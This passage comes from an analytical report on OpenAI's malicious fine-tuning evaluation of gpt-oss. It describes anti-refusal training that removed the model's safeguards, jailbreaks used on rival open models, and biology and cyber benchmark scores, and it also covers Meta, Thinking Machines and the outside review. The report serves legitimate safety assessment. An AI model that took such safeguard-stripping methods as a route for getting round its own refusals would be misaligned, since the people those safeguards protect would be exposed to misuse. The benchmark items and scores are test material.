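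Meta considered malicious fine-tuning for Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, but decided against it. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It compared the model with three other open models, including gpt-oss-120b, without retraining any of them. Meta acknowledged that some models had described how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it, perhaps because of their safety training, and that malicious fine-tuning would give a more complete assessment. It planned to explore the method in future evaluations.

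OpenAI's threat model was more realistic than Meta's assumption, which is hard to defend for a model that anyone can copy and modify. Most malicious users may well lack the skill to retrain a model, but one expert could do so and share the result.

On 15 October 2026, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Meta did additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that evaluations met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention a fine-tuning test, but Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report. Additional safety training may deter casual misuse, but OpenAI's anti-refusal run removed this kind of protection from gpt-oss.

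Thinking Machines, an American AI company that released two open-weight models in July 2026, came closest to repeating OpenAI's test. The larger model, Inkling, has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests on "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company explains that it fine-tuned both Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on CBRN and cybersecurity tasks. It found that they gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. The company credits OpenAI for the framework.

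In what it calls a study of "worst-case capabilities", Thinking Machines describes only the equivalent of OpenAI's anti-refusal training. It does not mention training the models to become better at biology or hacking, and it publishes no scores for the altered versions. Inkling scores 87.2% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b, so its test seems to have been weaker than OpenAI's even though the model was stronger. The results suggest that Inkling's refusals were not hiding unusual abilities, but they do not show what abilities an attacker with OpenAI's assumed skills and budget could add.

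## How capable in biology did the fine-tuned model become?

On most tests of biological knowledge, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3. It was clearly worse than o3 at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, and also worse than experienced scientists. OpenAI cited that weakness when it placed the model below the High threshold.

The results come from eight tests, four by OpenAI and four by SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, including those from AI. All eight are proxy evaluations made up of written questions, and nobody did laboratory work with a model's help.

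### OpenAI's four tests

The Gryphon Free Response test consists of long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific. It used a version of its older model o1-preview without the usual safety measures to mark the answers, and checked the marks against a biosecurity expert's judgement. OpenAI estimates that human experts would score only about 20%. The score may be this low because the marking schemes reward wide coverage of detail, which suits language models better than people.

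The Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting test, also made with Gryphon, is multiple-choice. Some answers are hard to get without tracking down the scientists who wrote the relevant papers, and others are known mainly to people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI never published the questions, so models should not have seen them in training. The test has two human baselines. Experts score 80% as a group when the most common answer to each question counts as theirs, and an individual expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%.

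ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find and fix a serious error inserted into a published laboratory procedure. Each question describes the altered procedure and the bad result that followed, then asks how to fix it. The research organization FutureHouse wrote the questions as multiple-choice. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of them, which makes the test harder and closer to real work, and had GPT-4o mark the short answers. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test. Their median score was 42%, and OpenAI used a higher figure of 54% as its main comparison. OpenAI blocked certain websites to stop models from looking up the original procedures, and checked the browsing records for cheating.

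OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, which may have been in a model's training data, so OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures they had used themselves that could not be found online. For each procedure, the scientists wrote three questions about an error and its consequences, often an error in physical technique, such as breaking up a tissue sample the wrong way. OpenAI received more than 100 procedures and kept 52. Twelve other scientists with doctorates answered one question on each procedure, and the models answered the same 52 questions. OpenAI set its warning level at the experts' 80th percentile, 36.4%, which is about 19 correct answers and close to the third-best expert's score.

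### SecureBio's four tests

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. A question can have several correct options. Many of the original questions include images, which gpt-oss cannot read, so OpenAI used 101 that need only text. The average expert scores 22%. This is a demanding comparison because the virologists could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. On the full test, o3 scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that matched their expertise.

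The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers the knowledge needed to work successfully with certain expert-selected pathogens. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 70 open-ended questions on subjects that only a few specialists know well, and many of the questions require the model to infer the result of an experiment or an interaction. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, all three tests are non-public and are meant to measure abilities that go beyond textbook knowledge and matter for misuse. Keeping the tests private makes it less likely that a model does well because it has seen the answers.

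### The scores

The tables below are transcribed from OpenAI's bar charts, so a difference of a point or less means little. Each row from the second to the fourth adds one step to the row above. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking are open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and they had no browser in these tests.

| OpenAI's tests, % | Gryphon | Tacit Knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
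|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| with anti-refusal training | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| and with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| and with extra biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, anti-refusal training and browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
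| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 63 (individual), 80 (group) | 42 (median), 54 (higher baseline) | 36.4 |

For SecureBio's tests, OpenAI also used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool built on DeepSeek R1, as its example of R1 with a browser.

| SecureBio's tests, % | HPCT | MBCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss with anti-refusal training | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
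| and with browsing | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| and with extra biology training | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| o3, anti-refusal training and browsing | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, no browsing | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research (R1 with browsing) | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |

The second table omits VCT because the transcription has no VCT score for o3, and some of the other scores may be listed under the wrong models. The VCT scores in the transcription all lie between 36% and 45%, so the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored well above the average virologist, but its exact rank among the models is uncertain.

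### How much came from each step

The contribution of each step is clearest on the Gryphon test. The model initially scored zero because it refused to answer. Anti-refusal training raised the score to 62.5%, browsing added 4.4 percentage points, and the extra biology training added 4.6, bringing it to 71.5%. Ending the refusals accounted for about 87% of the rise.

Those first 62.5 points came from the model complying with requests rather than from new ability. All of OpenAI's work on browsing and biology added nine points to the helpful-only model's score.

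Refusals can distort newer models' biology scores in the same way. In a 2026 evaluation of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, SecureBio compared it with two earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which refused between 35% and 90% of the HPCT and MBCT questions. Both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, so counting refusals as wrong answers would have ranked them far too low.

Refusals mattered much less on OpenAI's other three tests, where the released model already scored close to the helpful-only version. On Tacit Knowledge, browsing added 8.4 points, nearly all of the improvement. This is a little surprising, since the answers are supposed to be things people don't write down. Perhaps some of them are online, or the model found related material that let it rule out the wrong options.

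Browsing also added 7.6 points on WCB and 5.5 on HPCT, but only 0.6 on MBCT, which covers common methods that a model has probably learned already. It added 3.1 points on ProtocolQA and 0.9 on TroubleshootingBench. This pattern makes sense for a model that is weak at recalling facts, because browsing can supply a rare fact but helps less with working out which step of an unfamiliar procedure somebody got wrong.

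The extra biology training had the smallest effect, and it helped mainly on OpenAI's own tests. It added 4.6 points on Gryphon, 2.6 on ProtocolQA, 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench and 0.3 on Tacit Knowledge. On SecureBio's tests, scores fell 0.6 points on HPCT, rose 0.3 on MBCT and fell 1.7 on WCB. Several of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise, but the difference between the two groups of tests is what one would expect if the training had mostly taught the model to handle particular kinds of question. The training data resembled OpenAI's tests more than SecureBio's, and some of it came from the same sources, Gryphon and LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA.

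The small gain on protocol debugging is more informative than the other results because OpenAI had aimed its training at that skill. From the released model to the final one, the ProtocolQA score rose by 1.7 points, about two questions out of 108, and the TroubleshootingBench score rose by 2.7 points, between one and two questions out of 52. Anti-refusal training seems to have lowered the ProtocolQA score by four points, a drop that browsing and biology training then reversed. A drop of that size could be due to chance or to a small loss of ability that general tests such as GPQA did not detect.

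These breakdowns may depend on the order in which OpenAI added the steps. If it had given the model biology training before a browser, for example, the training might have supplied some of the facts that the model found by browsing, and so appeared more useful. We also can't tell from the scores how much of the browser's effect came from access to it and how much from practice in using it, because OpenAI trained the model to browse.

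### Repeated attempts

Wallace and colleagues used the Tacit Knowledge test for the majority voting that failed to raise the model's score.

Voting over many attempts helps on a question only when the model's most common answer is right. If a model picks the right option in 60% of its attempts, the vote will almost always be right, but if it picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong. These effects can cancel out over a whole test. OpenAI's result suggests that many of the model's remaining errors were the same wrong answer given repeatedly, as would happen if it lacked the fact or had learned something false.

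Voting is also awkward for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the tests on which gpt-oss did worst. They need short written answers, which seldom match word for word, so a second model would have to group them or choose the best, though an attacker could build such a system.

### How close it came to o3

The final version of gpt-oss scored slightly below o3 on the two Gryphon tests, by 0.5 points on the long-form questions and 1.2 on Tacit Knowledge. The gap was larger on the debugging tests, at 11.0 points on ProtocolQA (a difference of about 12 questions) and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench (a difference of three or four).

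gpt-oss and o3 performed about equally on SecureBio's tests, averaging 50.1% and 50.4% respectively across HPCT, MBCT and WCB. gpt-oss was 4.6 points ahead on HPCT and 1.3 ahead on MBCT, while o3 was 6.9 ahead on WCB. OpenAI's general conclusion that gpt-oss remained below o3 therefore depends mostly on the results for protocol debugging and, to a lesser extent, very rare knowledge.

OpenAI gave o3 anti-refusal training and a browser, but not the extra biology training it had used to try to make gpt-oss as capable as possible. o3 might have scored higher with that training, although its small effect on gpt-oss suggests that the difference would have been modest. Leaving it out made the comparison a more cautious test of gpt-oss, because OpenAI had already placed o3 below High, and gpt-oss would have been more likely to score below a stronger o3.

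OpenAI's hosted models have since scored well above both. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the 2026 model scored 68% on WCB, about nine points above GPT-5.5 and 20 above the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The model also outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

### How it compared with experts

The fine-tuned model outperformed experts on some tests but not others. It scored more than three times the expert estimate on Gryphon's long-form questions and beat the average virologist on VCT by a wide margin. On Tacit Knowledge, it beat an expert at the 80th percentile but did worse than the experts as a group. It scored 14 points below the median expert on ProtocolQA and 11 points below the 80th percentile of experts on TroubleshootingBench.

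The format of the tests explains part of this. Multiple-choice questions let a model compare options and rule some out, and a marking scheme for long answers rewards mentioning many relevant details. On the open-ended debugging questions, the model has to identify the one thing that went wrong without any options to choose from. This is closer to the situation of someone whose lab experiment has failed, which is a good reason to give the debugging tests extra weight. After the outside review, OpenAI explicitly kept ProtocolQA as a required part of its assessment.

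But VCT also tests troubleshooting, and the model beat the experts on it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that VCT is substantially more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, partly because VCT deliberately targets the practical know-how needed to work with animal pathogens, while LAB-Bench covers general research skills. If Epoch AI is right, ProtocolQA, one of the tests that OpenAI found most reassuring, is weaker evidence about misuse than VCT, on which gpt-oss did very well.

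TroubleshootingBench partly addresses that objection, because it also tests practical know-how and its procedures are not online. But it has only 52 questions. If they are treated as a random sample of possible questions, a score near 26% has a margin of error of about 12 points, slightly more than the gap between gpt-oss and the experts' 80th percentile. The comparison is more reliable than that margin suggests, because the experts and the models answered the same questions. Still, the expert figure comes from only twelve people, and gpt-oss would have matched it with five or six more correct answers. The ProtocolQA result is more reliable, because gpt-oss scored 14 points below even the expert median, and the margin of error is about eight or nine points.

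The High threshold concerns help to novices, but none of the eight tests included any. A model that is worse than an experienced biologist at spotting mistakes may still be much better at it than someone with little laboratory training. OpenAI seems to reason that a model weaker than experts at practical problems will often leave novices stuck. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't test how much novices would improve with a model that correctly diagnoses about a quarter of the faults.

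### Where the paper and the model card disagree

OpenAI described these tests in both the fine-tuning paper and the model card. The two accounts do not fully match, partly because the paper's scores come from the near-final checkpoint.

On Tacit Knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point above o3, whereas OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the highest scorer. The checkpoint may explain the difference. The transcribed scores agree with the card. The two models are about a point apart either way, so neither has a real lead.

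The difference over the virology test matters more. The card describes 350 troubleshooting questions with an average expert score of 40%, while the paper describes 101 text-only questions with an average of 22%. A model score in the low forties would be about equal to the first average but nearly double the second. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had replaced an outdated virology test on reviewers' advice, so the card's description is probably of the older version. The card also calls the test multimodal (using images as well as text) but doesn't explain how a text-only model took it.

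The paper and the model card both give an expert score of 54% on ProtocolQA, but the paper calls it the 80th percentile and the card calls it the experts' "consensus". The paper's label seems more likely to be right, because it isn't obvious what a consensus score would be on a test with free-text answers. The conclusion is the same under either label, because gpt-oss scored only 28.2%.

The card and the paper also treat browsing differently. According to the card, every version of gpt-oss could browse during the Gryphon long-form test, including those without malicious fine-tuning. In the paper, browsing is a separate step that added 4.4 points. The card's versions without fine-tuning may therefore have had an advantage that the paper's did not.

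### The uneven comparison with other open models

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during the work. It then concluded that on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

On OpenAI's own four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss trailed the best rival by 5.3 points on Gryphon but led by 1.1 on Tacit Knowledge, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI relied on the last two, which test debugging, when it placed gpt-oss below High. It is debatable whether the leads on those two tests count as "near". The lead on TroubleshootingBench is only about four questions, but it means gpt-oss gave 40% more correct answers than the best rival.

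The comparison was uneven because OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models, and it tested them without a browser except through the Perplexity tool. On the Gryphon questions, it used jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) on the rivals, whereas it had trained gpt-oss not to refuse. A jailbreak may work on some questions and fail on others, or make the answers worse.

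These differences mostly make gpt-oss look stronger relative to its rivals than it was. Wallace and colleagues expected this, and they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model in the comparison. A browser alone could raise a rival's score. R1 scored 26.7% on WCB without one, and the Perplexity tool scored 43.1%. Browsing may not explain all of that difference, since Perplexity launched its tool in February 2025, before R1-0528 existed, and the tool may have used another version of R1. OpenAI acknowledges that the browsing setup for R1 made the comparison less certain.

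The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat R1 with browsing by 3.0 points on HPCT, 4.5 on MBCT and 4.8 on WCB. This is the fairest published comparison with another open model because both could search the web, though only gpt-oss received the extra training.

A fairer comparison is between the helpful-only gpt-oss without a browser and rivals that also lacked one. Of these four models, gpt-oss ranks last on both Gryphon tests and second on ProtocolQA. It ranks first only on TroubleshootingBench, by 5.3 points, or about three questions. This evidence suggests that gpt-oss was about as capable in biology as other open models of its time, and perhaps a little better at practical troubleshooting.

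SecureBio's tests are less reassuring. When neither model had a browser, the helpful-only gpt-oss beat R1 by 4.6 points on HPCT, 4.9 on MBCT and 15.3 on WCB. The WCB gap is far larger than a few points of noise. The results don't include the two newest rivals, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, so they don't show whether either had closed the gap. OpenAI relied on its own follow-up comparisons to conclude that those two models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Its case that gpt-oss added little to what open models could do would have been stronger if SecureBio's private tests had included them too.

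The uneven treatment makes the comparison cautious about how much gpt-oss adds, but it may understate absolute risk because it leaves out what an attacker could get from the other models. Kimi K2 scored 74.6% on Tacit Knowledge with no browser and no extra training. If adding both had raised its score by 8.7 points, as it did for gpt-oss, Kimi K2 would have reached about 83%, above the experts' group score of 80%. This is only an illustration, since a model that already knows more may gain less from looking things up. Still, the true worst case among open models in August 2025 may have been higher than any score OpenAI published.

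## How capable in cybersecurity did the fine-tuned model become?

Malicious fine-tuning improved gpt-oss even less in cybersecurity than in biology. The model solved slightly more professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and it still scored below o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without help.

### Hacking puzzles and simulated networks

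In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver looks for secret text, the "flag", in a small system deliberately built with weaknesses. The flag may be on a web server running faulty software, inside a program the solver must take apart, or behind weak encryption. OpenAI took its challenges from public competitions, including Google's, and had an in-house expert sort them into high school, collegiate and professional levels. Every collegiate and professional challenge requires at least two exploitation steps, and OpenAI excluded any that a solver could complete by copying a textbook example.

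A cyber range is an imitation computer network. The model receives a goal and a login key, and has to make a plan, find weaknesses and combine them to reach the goal. OpenAI had five scenarios, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium one, the model had to move between several machines belonging to an online shop and exploit several weaknesses.

Both tests are easier than a real attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), CTF challenges test isolated skills along predefined paths. The ranges are more realistic, but they lack the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. They also contain less clutter than a network in daily use, so the right path is easier to find.

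Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, but they expected a cybersecurity professional to solve every range and most of the puzzles. They considered a poor score strong evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own, but they did not think a good score would prove that it had High capability.

### The training run

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the high school and collegiate challenges and some it had not sorted by level, 264 in total. It kept the professional challenges and the five ranges for testing, and used a separate public collection, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. CTF challenges suit RL because a flag is either right or wrong.

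The model worked in a terminal with security-testing software installed and could browse the web. Competitors often publish their solutions, so the model could have looked up the answers. To prevent this, OpenAI had o3 search several times for sites with solutions or source code for each challenge, and blocked every site o3 found. OpenAI also blocked pages that contained the flag or, in most cases, the name of the challenge, and its team saw no cheating.

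OpenAI trained its simulated attacker on puzzles and tested it mostly on harder puzzles. The training set was strong on cryptography but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. This omission is significant because a model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of real flaws.

### The scores

OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. The only outside comparison was o3. OpenAI used the ordinary version, without anti-refusal training, because it refused just 0.7% of the time.

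On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3. The model card describes the cybersecurity results as comparable to o3's, whereas Wallace and colleagues emphasize that every version of gpt-oss scored lower. Both descriptions are fair, given the three-point gap. OpenAI did not report the fine-tuned model's results on the easier puzzles because it had trained the model on them.

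Scoring below o3 is more reassuring in cybersecurity than in biology, because OpenAI considered o3 well below High in cybersecurity but thought its models were close to that threshold in biology. The study shows that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than a model OpenAI already sold access to. But the team tested no other open-weight model on these tasks, so the study doesn't show whether gpt-oss was the best hacking model that anyone could download in August 2025.

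On the ranges, OpenAI ran each scenario 30 times in three ways: with only the goal and the login key, with a rough plan as a hint, and with part of the code for a solution. Without help, every model scored 0%. This is good evidence that none of them could complete the scenarios alone, but it can't show which model is closest to succeeding, or how close.

OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether any model solved a scenario with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that at least one succeeded with them. The model card says that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". The difference matters for an attacker who can plan an operation but lacks the time or skill to carry it out, because a model that can succeed when given a plan could do much of the rest. The accounts agree on performance without hints, which was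 OpenAI's main measure.

### Why the training helped so little

Ending refusals and adding a browser, which produced most of the improvement in biology, did not help in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of cases.

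The 4% figure may understate how much browsing would help a real attacker. The puzzles are artificial, and OpenAI had blocked every site known to discuss their solutions. Someone attacking widely used software can read its documentation and public reports of its past flaws.

Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its commands could run, wasted time on slow ones, made errors with its tools and ignored useful hints. It also abandoned promising approaches too soon, sometimes guessing the flag instead. The team was not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking puzzles did little to change this behavior, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks.

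That explanation is convincing, but it also suggests that OpenAI's training targeted the wrong weakness. Better software around the model could fix some of these faults, for instance by warning it about time limits, correcting malformed commands and recording what it has tried. The outside reviewers had asked for stronger software of this kind.

The team also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal forerunner of o3, first in their original form and then reworded by gpt-oss in its own style. Neither version helped. Having the model propose several possible next commands and choose the best helped only a little, possibly because the choice depended on the model's own judgement, and a model that gives up on good approaches is unlikely to judge them well. No method added more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

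### How many attempts would an attacker need?

An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would get them, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the professional CTF scores:

pass@k = 100(1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and k is the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, like rolls of a die, the chance that all of them fail would be (1 − p)^k. The formula replaces k with k^α, which changes nothing when α is 1. When α is below 1, k attempts count as only k^α independent ones, so each further attempt adds less.

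The team estimated from this curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. It did not publish p or α. For illustration, if p were 0.10, the model would reach 75% after about 14 independent attempts, and α would have to be about 0.44 for it to need 367.

| Attempts per challenge | Solved if α = 1 | Solved if α = 0.436 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 14 | 77% | 28% |
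| 100 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 367 | practically 100% | 75% |

In this example, 367 real attempts are equivalent to only about 13 independent ones, and an attacker would have to make roughly five times as many real attempts to double that equivalent. The likely reason is that failures are correlated, as they seemed to be when OpenAI tried majority voting in biology. A model that misses the trick behind a puzzle will probably miss it again. Differences in difficulty have the same effect on the curve, because the model solves the easy puzzles in its first few attempts, leaving the hard ones for later attempts.

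The estimate of 367 attempts is rough. If the team fitted the curve to the 16 attempts per challenge that OpenAI describes in the model card, it extrapolated to about 23 times as many. The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge. If it can't solve some of them, it may never reach 75%, however many attempts it gets.

The paper is also inconsistent about the target. According to a caption, it would take hundreds of attempts to reach 50%, which the paper calls professional human level, although the team had no human baseline. But under the formula, if 75% takes 367 attempts and α is no greater than 1, 50% takes at most about 184. In the invented example, it takes about 75 attempts.

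Even if the number is right, needing that many attempts would stop only some attackers. Someone trying to break into a live network unnoticed can't risk hundreds of failures, because any of them might set off an alarm or lead the defenders to close the gap. But someone looking for flaws in open-source software can work on a private copy, where failures have no consequences and it is easy to tell when an attack works. Wallace and colleagues also draw this distinction, and think well-resourced groups working offline may be able to make that many attempts.

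Newer open-weight models have made offline work cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that a very long attempt at a cyber range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models from Chinese companies. At those prices, 367 attempts would cost about $17,000 with GLM-5.2 or less than $450 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An October 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release.

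### What has changed since August 2025

Newer closed models from OpenAI soon solved the ranges that gpt-oss and o3 had failed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025, passed all five, according to results OpenAI published in February 2026. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, but that doesn't explain the improvement, because the earlier models had failed all 30 of their attempts.

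Scores on CTF challenges rose just as quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports an increase from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI has changed its set of challenges over time, so these figures may not be comparable with the gpt-oss scores. Still, the rapid progress of general programming models fits the diagnosis that gpt-oss's main weakness was managing long tasks.

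OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* nonetheless placed that model below High in cybersecurity, though it predicted that other models would soon cross the threshold. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in this category. The model had reached the warning scores on professional CTF challenges, on a test of finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, and on an enlarged set of 15 ranges, 12 of which it solved.

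OpenAI called this a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent in biology. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none. The gpt-oss result was clearer, because the fine-tuned gpt-oss model had failed every cyber range unaided.

Seven months later, OpenAI was considering whether a model had reached the next cybersecurity threshold, Critical. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out this level of capability for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September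 it rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later.

The evidence for Astra's cybersecurity ability was much stronger than a score on puzzles. OpenAI reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during an automated test meant to cover known ones. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced abilities to approved users.

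No developer can do that with an open-weight model, so it matters how far such models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On AISI's shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had treated as High. It was further behind on long attacks against simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February 2026.

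In October, Epoch AI used its own combined measure of cyber ability to estimate the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model would match Astra in about March or April 2027. AISI warns against assuming it will stay the same, because closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026 and open models may not repeat them on the same schedule.

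## What did the outside reviewers examine, and what did they conclude?

OpenAI ran the malicious fine-tuning itself and chose most of the tests, so before the release it asked outsiders to check its work. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has published research on AI agents that exploit software flaws. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on half. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model and found it weaker than o3. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all its urgent recommendations, but it took no position on whether gpt-oss was below High. METR also objected that OpenAI had not published the thresholds behind that judgement.

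### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the fine-tuning paper and non-public details of its training data, its methods and the software it used for testing. According to METR, the material included transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI also held a one-hour question session with the researchers.

OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' recommendations and took them into account. The advice was more useful at that stage because OpenAI could still change the design, but the reviewers had no gpt-oss results to check when they commented on the method. METR later read the published paper to see how OpenAI had followed up.

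METR describes its work as a "methodology review", a term from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI. In such a review, outsiders judge whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, without rerunning them. This can expose a badly designed test, but the Forum warns that it cannot catch errors that emerge only during testing. Finding those requires repeating the tests, which the Forum considers especially helpful when a model falls just below a dangerous threshold. Neither OpenAI nor METR mentions an outsider repeating the protocol-debugging tests on gpt-oss, although those results did the most to keep the model below High.

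OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) that it asked for a review rather than an independent evaluation because few organizations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to fine-tune on this scale. That is a good reason not to ask METR to train its own version of gpt-oss, but a weaker one for not having METR test the version OpenAI had fine-tuned. Testing a model takes far less computing than training it, and OpenAI did have SecureBio test the fine-tuned model.

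### The limits on METR's remit

OpenAI wanted recommendations for better elicitation or additional evaluations. Each had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, rely on data OpenAI could obtain, and take no more than 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited ideas for mitigations. METR made one low-priority suggestion of this kind, which OpenAI did not adopt.

METR looked only at biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI asked METR whether its justifications for the High threshold were clear and whether it had drawn out the evidence properly, but not whether the justifications were valid.

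The three-week limit ruled out some of the most informative work, such as a careful trial of novices working with and without a model. METR could therefore improve the study OpenAI had designed but could not realistically ask for a very different one.

OpenAI described the review in stronger terms than METR did. The company wrote in the model card that it had engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its methodology, and in November that it had focused them on "confirmation of the claims". METR's post makes recommendations and describes what OpenAI did about them, but it does not confirm that an attacker could not bring gpt-oss to High capability.

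### The fate of the 22 recommendations

OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six as urgent. That leaves five from SecureBio and Kang, too few to account for the other six urgent ones. The totals would match if SecureBio or Kang had marked as urgent a recommendation that METR had given a lower priority, but OpenAI does not explain how it counted.

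METR made 17 recommendations and writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, but the rows of its own table add up to eight.

| METR's recommendations | Adopted, of all made | Adopted, of those marked urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 0 of 1 | none made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

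The ninth is probably METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI lists it as implemented, but METR considers it only partly addressed. The model card doesn't count METR's recommendations separately, and its list of implemented recommendations has 10 entries rather than 11, perhaps because OpenAI combined two of them.

By METR's count, OpenAI adopted most of METR's ideas for getting the model to perform better but only a third of its ideas for new tests. METR has published its six urgent recommendations but not the other 11. OpenAI told METR why it declined recommendations, but in the model card it gives reasons only for the three urgent ones it declined from any reviewer. The other eight it declined have not been disclosed, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was right to reject them.

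### What OpenAI changed

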